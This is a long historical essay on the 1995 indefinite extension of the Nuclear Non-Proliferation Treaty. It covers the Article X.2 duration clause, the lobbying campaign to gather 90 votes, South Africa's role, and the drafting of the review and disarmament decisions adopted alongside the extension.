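# The 1995 Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Its Unmet Side Bargains

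## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and why its future had to be decided in 1995

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons and five recognised holders have undertaken to negotiate disarmament. The treaty set its own duration for only the first twenty-five years. On 11 May 1995 its members, meeting in New York, decided that it would continue with no end date, a decision known as the indefinite extension. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) summarises the three other texts they adopted with it. One decision strengthened the regular reviews of the treaty. Another listed disarmament goals, including a ban on all nuclear tests, negotiations to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, and systematic cuts in arsenals. A resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and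 biological weapons and the means to deliver them. The package passed without a vote because no member called for one, which does not mean that every member agreed with it. Much of it is unfulfilled. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Negotiations on nuclear material have not begun, and the Middle East zone does not exist. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

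### What the members exchanged

By 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons, and governments expected others to follow. Graham recalls an American forecast of as many as twenty-eight nuclear powers in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989). Many of the likely candidates were friends of the United States. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020) lists Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy and Japan among the states that seemed able to build a weapon within ten years, along with India and neutral Sweden and Switzerland. Washington feared that an ally with its own bomb might drag the United States into a war it could not control.

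For many of these states, the case for a bomb depended on whether a rival would get one. Bunn (1994), a former American official who had worked on the treaty, writes that its basic purpose was to set a common rule, so that each state giving up the weapon could be assured that its neighbours had done the same.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only five members meet this definition, and all the others are non-nuclear-weapon states. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out each group's obligations. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring their weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make its own. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving nuclear weapons,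 making them or seeking help to make them. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that the material is not diverted to weapons. Article III also forbids all members from exporting nuclear material, or specialised equipment for producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

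In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states received two commitments. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with particular regard for developing countries. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Bunn calls this a compromise in which the nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons "for the time being".

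Some of the treaty's obligations are easier to check than others. An IAEA inspector can establish whether a country's plutonium is at its recorded location. Article VI sets no timetable and specifies no cuts, and members have disagreed almost from the start about whether the five nuclear-weapon states are negotiating in good faith.

### Why the treaty had a time limit

The United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting, and both wanted a permanent treaty. The American draft of August 1965 and the Soviet draft of the following month set no time limit, nor did the identical drafts that the two governments tabled in August 1967. According to Graham, unlimited duration was the usual practice in arms control. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water also had no time limit, but it allowed a member to withdraw on three months' notice if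 extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Article X.1 of the NPT allows withdrawal on the same terms, but also requires the member to explain those events to the United Nations Security Council.

Several industrial states that could have built a bomb did not think the right to withdraw in an emergency was enough. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against locking future generations in "an iron corset" that would burst as conditions changed. In January 1967, the planning director of West Germany's foreign ministry told an American official that the treaty might stop German firms from keeping up with modern technology, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco's history of the extension. Switzerland objected that nobody could foresee where nuclear science was going, and it refused to bind itself forever if the nuclear-weapon states failed to limit their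 arms.

Disarmament was thus one motive among several, and perhaps not the main one for West Germany and Italy. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, write that the two governments wanted to keep open the possibility of a jointly owned European nuclear force and to avoid both an open-ended commitment and a permanent division between states with and without the bomb. Bunn adds that both countries relied on their alliance with the United States as a substitute for a bomb of their own, and that alliance was not guaranteed to last.

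American officials had at first thought, wrongly, that a review conference every five years would meet the objection. In October 1967 Italy proposed a fixed term, its length left blank, that would renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice of leaving. The Soviet Union rejected this because it made leaving too easy. On 18 January 1968 the two superpowers put forward the compromise that became Article X.2, under which the treaty would run for twenty-five years and a conference would then decide how much longer it should last. One explanation for the number, Onderco reports, is that the nuclear age was itself barely twenty-five years old.

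Few governments welcomed the 25-year term. West Germany would have preferred five to ten years. Tanzania complained that developing countries would spend those 25 years in technological backwardness. Italy tried to put its provision for easy withdrawal back into the text, and the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, sent an irritated note in response, but Italy eventually voted for the treaty.

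### Article X.2 and the leverage it gave

The conference due in 1995 could make the treaty permanent, extend it for one further fixed period, or extend it for several fixed periods. The first two options are clear, and under the second the treaty would end when the period did. The third is harder to interpret because, as Bunn points out, two successive periods of twenty-five years are the same as one of fifty, and lawyers presume that drafters include every word for a reason. He concluded from the negotiating record that the plural was left over from the Italian proposal. The drafters had kept the idea of periods that follow one another automatically, but had replaced each government's right to leave with a right for the majority to stop the sequence, an arrangement called rolling extension.

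Graham, then general counsel of the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, read the plural differently. In his example, the members would meet every twenty-five years to certify that the treaty was working well and should continue. Bunn, who had held the same post in the 1960s, doubted that this was lawful, since the treaty provides for only one extension conference. Under Graham's reading, the treaty might lapse if a meeting deadlocked, whereas under Bunn's it would remain in force.

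Article X.2 also did not specify what would happen if the 1995 conference reached no decision. India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the United Nations in 1988 that the treaty would expire. Graham replied that it would continue until the members agreed otherwise, and he had some good evidence from the negotiations. Egypt, for example, had accepted the clause on condition that it could not end the treaty after twenty-five years. But Graham worked for a government that wanted permanence, and even Bunn, who did not oppose the treaty, wrote that the whole bargain would be lost without an extension. This uncertainty gave governments that depended on the treaty good reason to make sure the conference reached a decision.

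The voting rule mattered even more, because no state could veto the extension decision. It needed only a majority of all the parties, which in 1995 meant 90 of 178 votes, and the nuclear-weapon states had five. Amending the treaty requires a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's governing board, so any of the five can block an attempt to put a deadline into Article VI. Bunn judged that the non-nuclear-weapon states would have real bargaining power for the first time since joining. He expected them to use it to seek an end to testing, a halt to the production of weapons material, deeper cuts in arsenals and firmer assurances against nuclear attack.

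The same rules limited how the non-nuclear-weapon states could use that power. Graham argued that the conference could choose a duration but could not attach new substantive conditions, because a condition would amount to an amendment and would have to pass under the amendment rule, which included a veto. On that reading, anything these states won had to be a side bargain, meaning a promise made to win consent to a treaty decision but not written into the treaty as a condition. A permanent extension would also end this leverage, because Article X.2 provides for no second decision.

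### Twenty years of reviews

Before 1995, members' main opportunity to press for disarmament was the review conference, normally held every five years to examine how the treaty is being carried out. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) describes the first four, all held in Geneva. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, took part in the 1985 review and presided over the 1995 conference. The usual aim was a final declaration that no member opposed. The rules allowed votes, and the Non-Aligned Movement, the grouping of mostly developing countries that stood outside the Cold War blocs, had majority support for its positions, but it did not force votes. Dhanapala credits the movement's magnanimity and good sense, though he came from a non-aligned country himself. The movement also had little to gain from outvoting the nuclear-weapon states on disarmament, since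 a majority could not make them disarm.

In 1975, when the treaty had 91 members, the drafting committee could not agree on disarmament. The Swedish president of the conference, Inga Thorsson, wrote her own declaration, and the members accepted it after some changes. The 1980 conference ended without a declaration. Members disagreed over the slow pace of disarmament, the lack of a test ban, assurances against nuclear attack, and controls on nuclear trade that many developing countries thought discriminatory. The 1985 conference agreed on a text only by recording the disagreement over a test ban instead of resolving it.

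The 1990 conference broke down, largely over the test ban again. Graham later blamed a single Mexican delegate, Miguel Marín Bosch. Dhanapala and Rydell also mention bad personal relations and poor management. But a test ban had divided the members at every review since 1975, so the choice of delegates can explain only part of the failure.

Arab members of the treaty had a separate grievance over Israel, which has never joined. Because Israel had not exploded a device before 1967, it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Graham noted in 1989 that Israel operated a reactor without safeguards and that, according to published reports, its activities had brought it close to a weapon. In 1981 it had destroyed a safeguarded Iraqi reactor. The Arab members had therefore renounced a weapon that they believed Israel either had or could soon have, and Israel had no treaty obligation to give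 it up. For this reason, the Arab states nearest Israel refused to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Bunn warned that they were unlikely to support a long extension of the NPT without some progress in restricting Israel's capability.

### The position in 1995

When the conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, the treaty was in some respects stronger than it had ever been. The Cold War was over. France and China had joined in 1992, so all five nuclear-weapon states attended a review for the first time. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear arsenal and joined the treaty. The United States and Russia had agreed on large reductions, and diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a test ban. Of the 178 members, 175 took part.

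Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while a member of the treaty, and North Korea had threatened to leave it. Both cases strengthened the argument for making the treaty permanent, although they showed that membership alone did not stop a determined government. On disarmament, Dhanapala and Rydell mention estimates that more nuclear weapons existed in 1995 than in 1968, when the treaty opened for signature. Non-aligned governments often cited such figures.

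The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, the depositary states that keep the treaty's official records, all wanted the indefinite extension. By then, the European governments whose objections had produced Article X.2 wanted it too. Onderco attributes their change of mind partly to American military assistance and security guarantees, and partly to a growing distaste for nuclear weapons, particularly in Germany. The resistance came from members of the Non-Aligned Movement. Their main complaint, which Switzerland had also raised in 1967, was that the nuclear-weapon states had not done enough to disarm.

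## Assembling a majority for a permanent treaty

Indefinite extension needed 90 votes, a majority of all the treaty's parties, so an absent state had the same effect as one that voted no. Only 84 of the 140 parties attended the 1990 review conference. Under the same rule, a decision there would have needed 71 votes, or about 85 per cent of the states present. Had only 84 parties attended in 1995, even a unanimous vote would have fallen six short. With 175 present, 90 votes amounted to just over 51 per cent of those attending.

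### Finding ninety governments

Attendance was still a worry seven months before the conference. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti 2020) reports that barely half the members came to a preparatory meeting in September 1994. The book is the edited record of a 2018 meeting in Rotterdam, where eight people who had worked on the extension discussed it with historians, using newly released documents. It is a good source on tactics because retired officials can admit to things that serving ones cannot. But seven of the eight had worked for governments that backed permanence: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and South Africa. The other, Nabil Fahmy, was Egyptian. Nobody spoke for Mexico, Venezuela, Indonesia or Iran. Participants could correct the transcript, and the editors removed two passages on request.

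*After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995), written within months of the conference, is more useful for the numbers. Tariq Rauf had been on the Canadian delegation, and Rebecca Johnson had reported on the proceedings daily as an independent analyst. They write that in early 1995 Canada judged that permanence was the leading option but still lacked a legal majority. Canadian officials listed 74 governments to lobby in March and April, of which 27 leaned towards permanence, 19 leaned against it and 28 were undecided.

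The opening speeches in April gave a clearer picture. The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document* (1995) records that 116 parties took part in the general debate. By Rauf and Johnson's tally, about 80 of them backed indefinite extension in one way or another, ten opposed it, seven preferred another arrangement and the rest did not commit themselves. That left supporters about ten votes short of a majority. But 59 of the states attending had not spoken. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, held private consultations that included some of these states and concluded that a majority existed.

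The supporters then set out to prove it by collecting signatures. Britain supplied a one-sentence draft decision making the treaty permanent, and Canada kept the list of sponsors. The list opened on 19 April and had 65 names by 1 May. It reached 90 on 4 May, one day before the deadline for proposals. On 5 May Canada submitted the draft with 103 sponsors. The *Final Document* lists them all by name, although Onderco and Nuti give the number as 104. Eight more states joined later, bringing the total to 111.

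Rauf and Johnson trace the idea of such a list to the Russian ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, at a meeting in Geneva on 21 March. In Rotterdam, 23 years later, Berdennikov did not remember suggesting it before the conference. He said the supporters adopted the list after spending the first week in New York talking to delegates without success. Rauf and Johnson's account is probably right, since the list opened only two days into the conference.

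Some governments that wanted a permanent treaty were slow to sign, including Australia, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland and some non-aligned states. They feared that the sponsors would force the decision through once they had 90 signatures, before the conference had agreed on the disarmament goals and the stronger reviews. The number of signatures therefore reflected satisfaction with the talks on those issues as well as support for a permanent treaty.

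### Persuasion and pressure

The effort to raise attendance had begun two years earlier. In May 1993 the first preparatory meeting accepted an American proposal to hold the conference in New York instead of Geneva, the usual venue. The stated reason was that many small states have a mission to the United Nations in New York but none in Geneva. Joseph Pilat, who had advised the American delegation, told the Rotterdam meeting that the move was also meant to reduce the influence of the specialist ambassadors at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva.

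Washington also encouraged new states to join the treaty. Each new member that supported permanence added a whole vote to the supporters' side but raised the majority they needed by only half a vote. The United States Department of Energy paid to fly in a representative of Palau, a new member from the Pacific. Michael Weston, who led the British delegation, called the drive to bring small states to New York the most extensive lobbying campaign he had ever known.

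Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands and Sven Jurschewsky, who had designed Canada's strategy, both recalled that many ambassadors in New York worked without instructions and made policy themselves. A foreign minister's promise might never reach the ambassador who would vote, so the campaigners had to lobby both.

Thomas Graham, by then the American special representative for the extension, concentrated on capitals and tried to visit the states he expected others to follow, among them South Africa, Indonesia, Egypt, Mexico, Colombia, Germany and Japan. Berdennikov found such trips less informative. In many countries, he said, officials had to ask what the NPT was, and after hearing its whole history they promised to report to their superiors.

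Alongside the visits, the nuclear-weapon states, except China, and their allies made what Rauf and Johnson call endless démarches, or formal representations to other governments. Many of these irritated governments that had already decided for their own reasons to support permanence, and gave others a reason to ask for a secret vote. Rauf and Johnson think the powerful states had underestimated how many developing countries valued the treaty, but they add that some delegations were badly prepared and needed to hear the case more than once.

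The main target was the Non-Aligned Movement. Its members made up over half the parties, and 89 refusals would have made a majority impossible. Graham said in Rotterdam that a united non-aligned position would have meant certain defeat. Weston said Britain aimed to prevent any consensus within the movement, which he summed up as "divide and rule". There is little reason to doubt this, since the admission went against his own side's interest. According to Ramaker, a few governments with strong views usually set the movement's position and the others followed, but most of the others were open to argument when diplomats approached them individually.

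Fahmy disputed this. He said that even the states the Western diplomats called radical wanted the treaty to continue, but that they opposed extending it indefinitely and wanted more disarmament in return for any extension. Canada took some account of this. It brought together an informal group of 16 governments from different blocs, including Cameroon, Ethiopia, Fiji, Senegal, Singapore and South Africa, to argue for permanence combined with more accountability.

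### South Africa's choice

South Africa's first democratic government had been in office for less than a year when the conference opened. Graham recalled that Washington had identified the country early as the key state because of Nelson Mandela's standing, its decision to give up its own nuclear weapons, and the trust it had from non-aligned leaders. In the general debate, its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, supported indefinite extension and proposed a set of principles on disarmament and non-proliferation to accompany it.

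In Rotterdam, Abdul Minty, an anti-apartheid campaigner who advised the delegation, explained the choice. African governments were planning a permanent zone free of nuclear weapons, and South Africa did not think such a zone could rest on a temporary treaty. It also feared that a fixed term would give any government that wanted a bomb a date to prepare for. Minty's colleagues hoped for complete nuclear disarmament within about twenty years and believed a permanent treaty combined with firm principles was the best way to achieve it.

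Others have suspected American influence. Matias Spektor, a Brazilian historian, told Minty that officials in developing countries had at the time accused Mandela's government of acting on Washington's behalf. South Africa certainly needed American investment. According to Graham, Vice President Al Gore and Nzo told their delegations at the start of the conference to work together. Minty replied to Spektor that no government had made the accusation to him, and that South Africa was not ashamed to work with any country it agreed with.

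Jurschewsky gave a third account, in which the principles grew out of conversations he began with a South African diplomat, Peter Goosen, at a pool table near Southampton. He said the two had a draft ready the day before the conference. Minty said that Goosen had no authority for such talks and that the ideas came from a debate inside the government that Minty himself had led. Jurschewsky and Minty each had an obvious interest in claiming credit, but both may be describing what they saw. Career diplomats from the apartheid years had little contact with the new political appointees, who may not have known what the diplomats were discussing abroad.

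The documents offer limited evidence on whether South Africa acted at Washington's request. Minty remembered the decision as coming on the eve of the conference, too late to consult many governments. Michal Onderco pointed out to him that archival papers date it to 1 or 2 April, two weeks earlier, and that a letter outlining the principles went to Washington on 3 April. So South Africa told the Americans early, but this does not show that they had asked for the decision. South Africa's ambassador had also told Washington that its support depended on an outcome that would bring the two sides together. South Africa belonged to Canada's informal group but never sponsored Canada's draft, which contained no promises. That would be odd for a government simply doing as Washington wished, though it does not rule out American influence on the choice of permanence itself.

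### Bandung and the three drafts

Non-aligned ministers met at Bandung in Indonesia from 25 to 27 April, during the second week of the conference, with several incompatible positions. Indonesia and Iran wanted a rolling extension. Nigeria preferred a single short term, and Venezuela had its own version of a renewable 25-year period. Egypt would not endorse any option without progress towards Israeli membership of the treaty. South Africa defended permanent extension and took heavy criticism for it. Minty said that South Africa asked the others only to consider its proposal and add to it if they wished.

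The ministers could not agree on a common position. Berdennikov recalled that they declared support for extending the treaty without specifying for how long, and the Russian delegation took this to mean that non-aligned governments were free to support a permanent extension. Jurschewsky had thought the meeting so important that he sent instructions to get somebody into the room, although he knew Canada had no right to be there.

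When the deadline passed on 5 May, the conference had three drafts before it.

| Submitted by | Proposal | Sponsors on 5 May | Joined later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Indefinite extension, with recommendations for action on disarmament | Mexico alone | None |
| Canada | Indefinite extension, with nothing attached | 103 | 8 |
| Indonesia | Rolling extension in periods of 25 years, continuing unless a majority decided otherwise | 11 | 3 |

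The Indonesian draft was the only real alternative to permanence, and it came too late. Its supporters did not agree on 25-year periods until Bandung, by which time the Canadian list was already filling up. Rauf and Johnson think it might have won wider support if the non-aligned leaders had proposed it months earlier. Some governments saw little difference between a rolling extension and a permanent one, except that the rolling version might keep more pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. Western diplomats had spent months presenting every alternative as legally ambiguous, and the wording of Article X.2 made this easy.

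Mexico's draft accepted a permanent treaty, so it conflicted only with the American wish for an extension without conditions. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín Bosch, did not seek sponsors for it. Graham believed that Mexico had never meant to compete with Canada and only wanted its view on record, and he said that the White House had panicked over nothing. Fahmy and the American scholar William Potter, who both knew Marín Bosch, thought it was unlike him to submit a proposal and then not promote it. They suspected that his government had restrained him.

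Onderco and Nuti's summary of the Rotterdam discussions supports that suspicion. It reports that the White House contacted national leaders about their delegates in at least two cases, asking Mexico to silence Marín Bosch and Venezuela to remove Adolfo Taylhardat, the ambassador who had promoted the Venezuelan plan. Mexico was in a weak position to refuse because an American-led rescue had just saved its economy from collapse, as Secretary of State Warren Christopher had mentioned shortly before the conference.

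The evidence of an effect is stronger for Venezuela. Harald Müller, an adviser to the German delegation, recalled that Taylhardat had left his own delegation by the time Indonesia submitted its draft, and Venezuela later became one of the eight late sponsors of Canada's draft. Müller also attributed Taylhardat's campaign to disappointment at not becoming president of the conference. Neither Taylhardat nor Marín Bosch, who had died the year before, was there to reply.

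### Why there was no vote

With 103 sponsors, the supporters of indefinite extension could apparently have won a vote, but the members had never agreed how to vote. Some non-aligned governments wanted a secret ballot, which would have removed much of the pressure on them, while the supporters wanted an open one. The dispute lasted so long that the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopted its rules of procedure only on 10 May, the day before the decision.

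The Canadian list was partly a way round this problem, because sponsors had already declared their support in public. But Potter doubted that all of them would have voted the same way in secret. If no other government had supported permanence, 14 defections among the 103 sponsors would have left 89 votes, one short of a majority. By 11 May there were 111 sponsors, and it would have taken 22 defections to fall short.

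Graham had told Dhanapala early on that the United States would vote only for indefinite extension and would be happy to win by a single vote. Russia and Britain also wanted to secure a majority in case they needed it. Dhanapala himself had favoured a rolling extension of 25 years, according to Graham, but most of all he wanted an outcome that would not divide the members. His consultations had convinced him that most delegations wanted this too. A defeated minority would have remained bound by the treaty but kept its right to withdraw.

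Some supporters of permanence had their own reasons to avoid a vote. Müller recalled that lawyers in the German foreign ministry doubted whether a vote would be legally secure while the voting rule was in dispute. German officials also feared that a vote would split the European Union, where Ireland, Sweden and Austria were reluctant to accept permanence without more on disarmament.

Dhanapala dealt with the promises first. He brought 25 governments together in private talks on the principles and the review process, and proposed language on the extension only when agreement on those was near. His adviser Ben Sanders, a retired Dutch diplomat, helped with the wording. The decision states only that "a majority exists among States party to the Treaty for its indefinite extension", and that the treaty will therefore continue. Opponents could let this pass without changing their minds, because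 a majority did exist.

Canada had meanwhile prepared for a possible objection by calling meetings of the sponsors on 10 May and on the morning of 11 May. More than 90 delegations attended each one, so everyone could see how a vote would end. At noon on 11 May the members adopted the extension without a vote, and the states that had submitted the three earlier drafts did not pursue them.

The effort to avoid a vote gave bargaining power to any state that threatened to call one, and Egypt used this to press its demands on the Middle East. Resentment also remained, and the next day the conference failed to agree on a final declaration about the treaty's first 25 years, partly because some non-aligned governments felt that the nuclear-weapon states had already pushed them too far.

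### Explaining the result

Rauf and Johnson argue that most governments supported a long extension because they judged that it served their own security. This fits the treaty's basic purpose of reassuring neighbours and the 80 or so speeches in favour during the first days. However, those speeches came after two years of lobbying, and Rauf had worked for the government that collected the signatures, so he had some reason to describe the signatories as persuaded rather than coerced. National security also explains very well why nobody tried to end the treaty in 1995, but less well why the members gave up the chance to decide again, since a rolling extension would have protected the same states from the same neighbours.

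A second explanation is American power. During the Cold War, a non-aligned government under pressure from Washington could turn to Moscow. By 1995 it could not, and Moscow wanted the same result anyway. On this view, the United States used its dominance to get the permanent treaty that the two superpowers together had failed to get in the 1960s, and gave very little in return. The messages to Mexico and Venezuela and the collapse of non-aligned unity support this. But the United States was just as dominant in January 1995, when the supporters still lacked a majority. The comparison with the 1960s is also weaker than it looks, because much of the resistance then came from American allies such as West Germany and Italy, which by 1995 wanted permanence too. American power explains the failure of the alternatives better than it explains the 90 signatures.

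In his history of the extension, Onderco puts more weight on how that power worked, through a network of allies and partners who lobbied, drafted and carried messages. A sceptic could answer that a dominant state will always have such a network, but at least one part of this one was not simply an instrument of American policy. *The Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the NPT Extension* (Onderco, 2019) describes that part, a private group that Sanders and the British academic John Simpson founded in 1986.

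The programme trained diplomats in the technical and legal details of the treaty, which few governments outside the great powers taught. By 1995 its newsletter went to 2,797 recipients in 117 countries. It held conferences on four continents, with long breaks so that delegates could get to know each other. Private foundations, most of them American, provided almost all of its money. The programme treated the treaty as worth keeping, but its core group included several opponents of indefinite extension, including Dhanapala and Taylhardat. Dhanapala used one of its conferences in 1994 to try out his ideas and learn what other governments thought.

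Onderco accepts that nobody can prove how much difference the programme made. Taylhardat belonged to it and still campaigned against permanence, so membership did not determine anyone's position. But the programme can explain how the people who put the compromise together knew each other well enough to do so quickly. The pool table in Jurschewsky's story was at one of its meetings.

The last explanation is that the supporters won the result by making real concessions. The participants in Rotterdam broadly agreed that Canada could not have collected or kept its signatures without offering something in return, and the hesitation of Australia, Sweden and the others supports this. Rauf and Johnson estimate that the promises persuaded perhaps a third of the members to accept permanence without a vote. The sponsorship figures are consistent with this estimate. Of the 174 states that remained after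 North Korea withdrew from the proceedings, 63, or 36 per cent, never signed Canada's draft. Not all of the 63 were opponents, since they included South Africa.

The concessions therefore helped both to build the majority and to avoid a vote, but the United States might have conceded more. Onderco and Nuti report that it had been prepared to consider a legally binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none. It never had to make that offer because the other governments accepted less.

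## Drafting the disarmament and review promises

Decision 1, on reviews of the treaty, and Decision 2, on disarmament goals, contain the promises that helped win over hesitant governments. Decision 3 contains the extension itself. Much of the drafting was an attempt to satisfy both the hesitant governments, which wanted promises substantial enough to justify giving up their leverage, and the nuclear-weapon states, which wanted to be sure that a broken promise could never end the treaty.

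### What the decisions contain

The treaty guaranteed only one review conference, in 1975. Rauf and Johnson explain that each later one took place because a majority of members asked for it. The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopted Decision 1, which made five-yearly conferences the rule. From 1997, the decision also added a preparatory meeting, normally of ten working days, in each of the three years before a conference, with a fourth in the conference year if necessary.

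Earlier preparatory meetings had dealt mainly with procedure. The new ones were to consider ways of carrying out the treaty, including the goals in Decision 2, and make recommendations. The review conferences were to "look forward as well as back", evaluating the previous five years and identifying where members should make further progress. Decision 1 did not change the practice of seeking a final document that no member opposed.

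Decision 2 has twenty paragraphs, and the most important is a "programme of action" for Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause. Its first goal was for the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests no later than 1996. This goal covered only the treaty's text and did not oblige any state to sign or ratify it. Until the ban entered into force, the nuclear-weapon states were to exercise "utmost restraint", wording that China could accept while still testing.

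The second goal was the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of negotiations to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in weapons. Dhanapala and Rydell note that the members could not agree on how to treat existing stocks. The NPT's members also could not deliver the promised results by themselves, because the negotiating forum, the Conference on Disarmament, works by consensus and included India and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT.

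The third goal was for the nuclear-weapon states to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons globally and eventually eliminate them. The text contains no figure, baseline or date. A separate paragraph covers security assurances, which are promises to protect states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack. It is even weaker, providing only that members should consider further steps, which "could" include a legally binding agreement.

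Other parts of Decision 2 were useful to the nuclear-weapon states and their allies. Members without safeguards agreements were to conclude them without delay. Exporters were to require non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities before receiving new supplies of nuclear material or specialised equipment, whereas Article III requires safeguards only on the exported material. The exporting governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group had adopted this stricter rule in 1992. Joseph Pilat told the Rotterdam meeting recorded by Onderco and Nuti that delegates at the 1990 review conference had already agreed on the wording, which was lost when the conference failed to produce a final document.

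### The South African proposal and its authors

In January 1995, according to Selezneva in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, South Africa proposed extending the treaty for successive fixed periods, each beginning only after a positive vote. Peter Goosen, the senior official responsible, had wanted to build a bridge "away from indefinite extension". By April the government had given up the periodic vote and was relying on a set of principles to keep pressure on the nuclear-weapon states.

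Foreign Minister Alfred Nzo presented the principles on 19 April. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), a report by the research group ACRONYM, describes eight broad areas that were to serve as a "lodestar" without amending the treaty. Nzo also proposed a review committee that would meet between conferences, with sub-committees for particular subjects. Dhanapala asked the South African delegation to turn these ideas into two papers, one on principles and one on reviews.

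Jurschewsky, the Canadian strategist, traced the principles to his private talks with Goosen, while Minty traced them to a debate inside the South African government. Onderco and Nuti also include an account from Harald Müller, a German adviser outside both delegations, who was present when Jurschewsky and Goosen talked near Southampton in April 1994. He recalled a general conversation about a more serious review system with yardsticks for progress. They did not settle what the yardsticks would be, except that disarmament had to be among them.

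According to Jurschewsky, the talks continued in person for another year and became very specific by the eve of the conference. He kept them from most of his delegation. Open Canadian support would have damaged South Africa's standing in the Non-Aligned Movement, and Washington still hoped for an extension without conditions. He and Goosen mainly discussed what the five nuclear-weapon states would accept, and hardly discussed what the non-aligned governments wanted.

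Minty knew nothing of these talks at the time. But he remembered that the drafts he saw in Pretoria were very weak in places, and he thought the officials who prepared them might have asked Western governments what would pass. This fits Jurschewsky's story fairly well. Most likely, the two diplomats worked out an outline, and Minty and his colleagues strengthened it and made it government policy.

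Neither man invented the goals. Non-aligned governments had demanded a test ban for twenty years. A Mexican paper of 21 April listed a test ban, a fissile material treaty, security assurances, stronger safeguards and disarmament. In November 1994 Graham had written a memorandum on what Washington would have to concede, and he recalled that it was not very different from the final principles. South Africa's contribution was to connect the goals to the review process, so that they no longer depended on limiting the treaty's duration.

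### Writing the text in a small group

Dhanapala negotiated the text in private with 25 of the 175 governments at the conference. Dhanapala and Rydell's list of the 25 includes the five nuclear-weapon states and several governments that had resisted permanence, among them Indonesia, Iran, Mexico and Egypt. Finland and Argentina were left out to keep the group small. Peru got a seat only after the Venezuelan ambassador left the conference. None of the small island states that Western diplomats had worked hard to bring to New York took part.

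Dhanapala encouraged the political groups' coordinators to report back to their members and considered the process transparent, but Onderco and Nuti write that most delegations had no input into the wording of the principles. A delegation outside the room could send comments through its coordinator but could not reply when somebody rejected them. Graham also recalled that 20 to 25 representatives met in the Australian ambassador's apartment a few days before the end and settled several major points.

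The committee that was supposed to review disarmament was open to every member, but its senior diplomats went to the president's talks instead. It produced a 32-page draft full of disputed passages, including eight versions of one paragraph on nuclear weapons stationed abroad.

Minty learned that, in the private talks, one of the five nuclear-weapon states had dismissed South Africa's position on disarmament and his own officials had not objected. He went into the meeting and warned that South Africa might withdraw its proposal, and that state backed down. Michael Weston, the head of the British delegation, remembered being horrified when Minty appeared, because the British had thought they knew South Africa's position and could accept it.

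The review decision caused less trouble. On 1 May Germany submitted a two-page outline that included the idea that reviews should look forward as well as back. Dhanapala's first version provided for one-week preparatory meetings, which Indonesia got extended to ten days. According to ACRONYM, the nuclear-weapon states insisted on calling the new meetings "preparatory committees", in line with past practice, although everybody understood that their work would be much wider.

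Nzo's proposal for permanent sub-committees failed. Minty blamed a lack of time to persuade the different groups. Russia was sceptical of the whole exercise because it did not want reviews to become negotiations on new measures. Near the end, an Indonesian diplomat asked Graham to let the preparatory meetings discuss the principles as well as procedure. "Come on, Tom, give us a crumb," he said, and Graham immediately agreed. In 2018 Graham was unsure whether anybody had written this concession down, but it is in the fourth paragraph of Decision 1.

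### Keeping the promises separate from the extension

Graham said that Washington would not accept, for example, a clause ending the NPT if governments had not signed a test ban by 1996. About a month before the conference, according to Selezneva, Vice President Al Gore wrote to South Africa's deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, supporting stronger reviews as long as they did not encumber the treaty or "cloud its duration".

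Germany had legal reasons for the same view. Like Graham, Müller argued that a condition would amount to an amendment, which governments might also have to ratify. German officials also could not work out what would happen if somebody failed to meet a condition.

Mexico originally wanted its disarmament measures annexed to the extension decision, but Dhanapala kept the extension in its own text. He also took the review process out of the draft declaration of principles, saying that this would make early agreement on it easier. This led to three decisions, which the members adopted one at a time.

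Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, wanted more explicit links between the three decisions, and Dhanapala added cross-references. Decision 1 directs the preparatory meetings to consider the goals in Decision 2, and the preamble of Decision 3 emphasises the other two decisions. But a preamble normally explains a decision without adding obligations to it.

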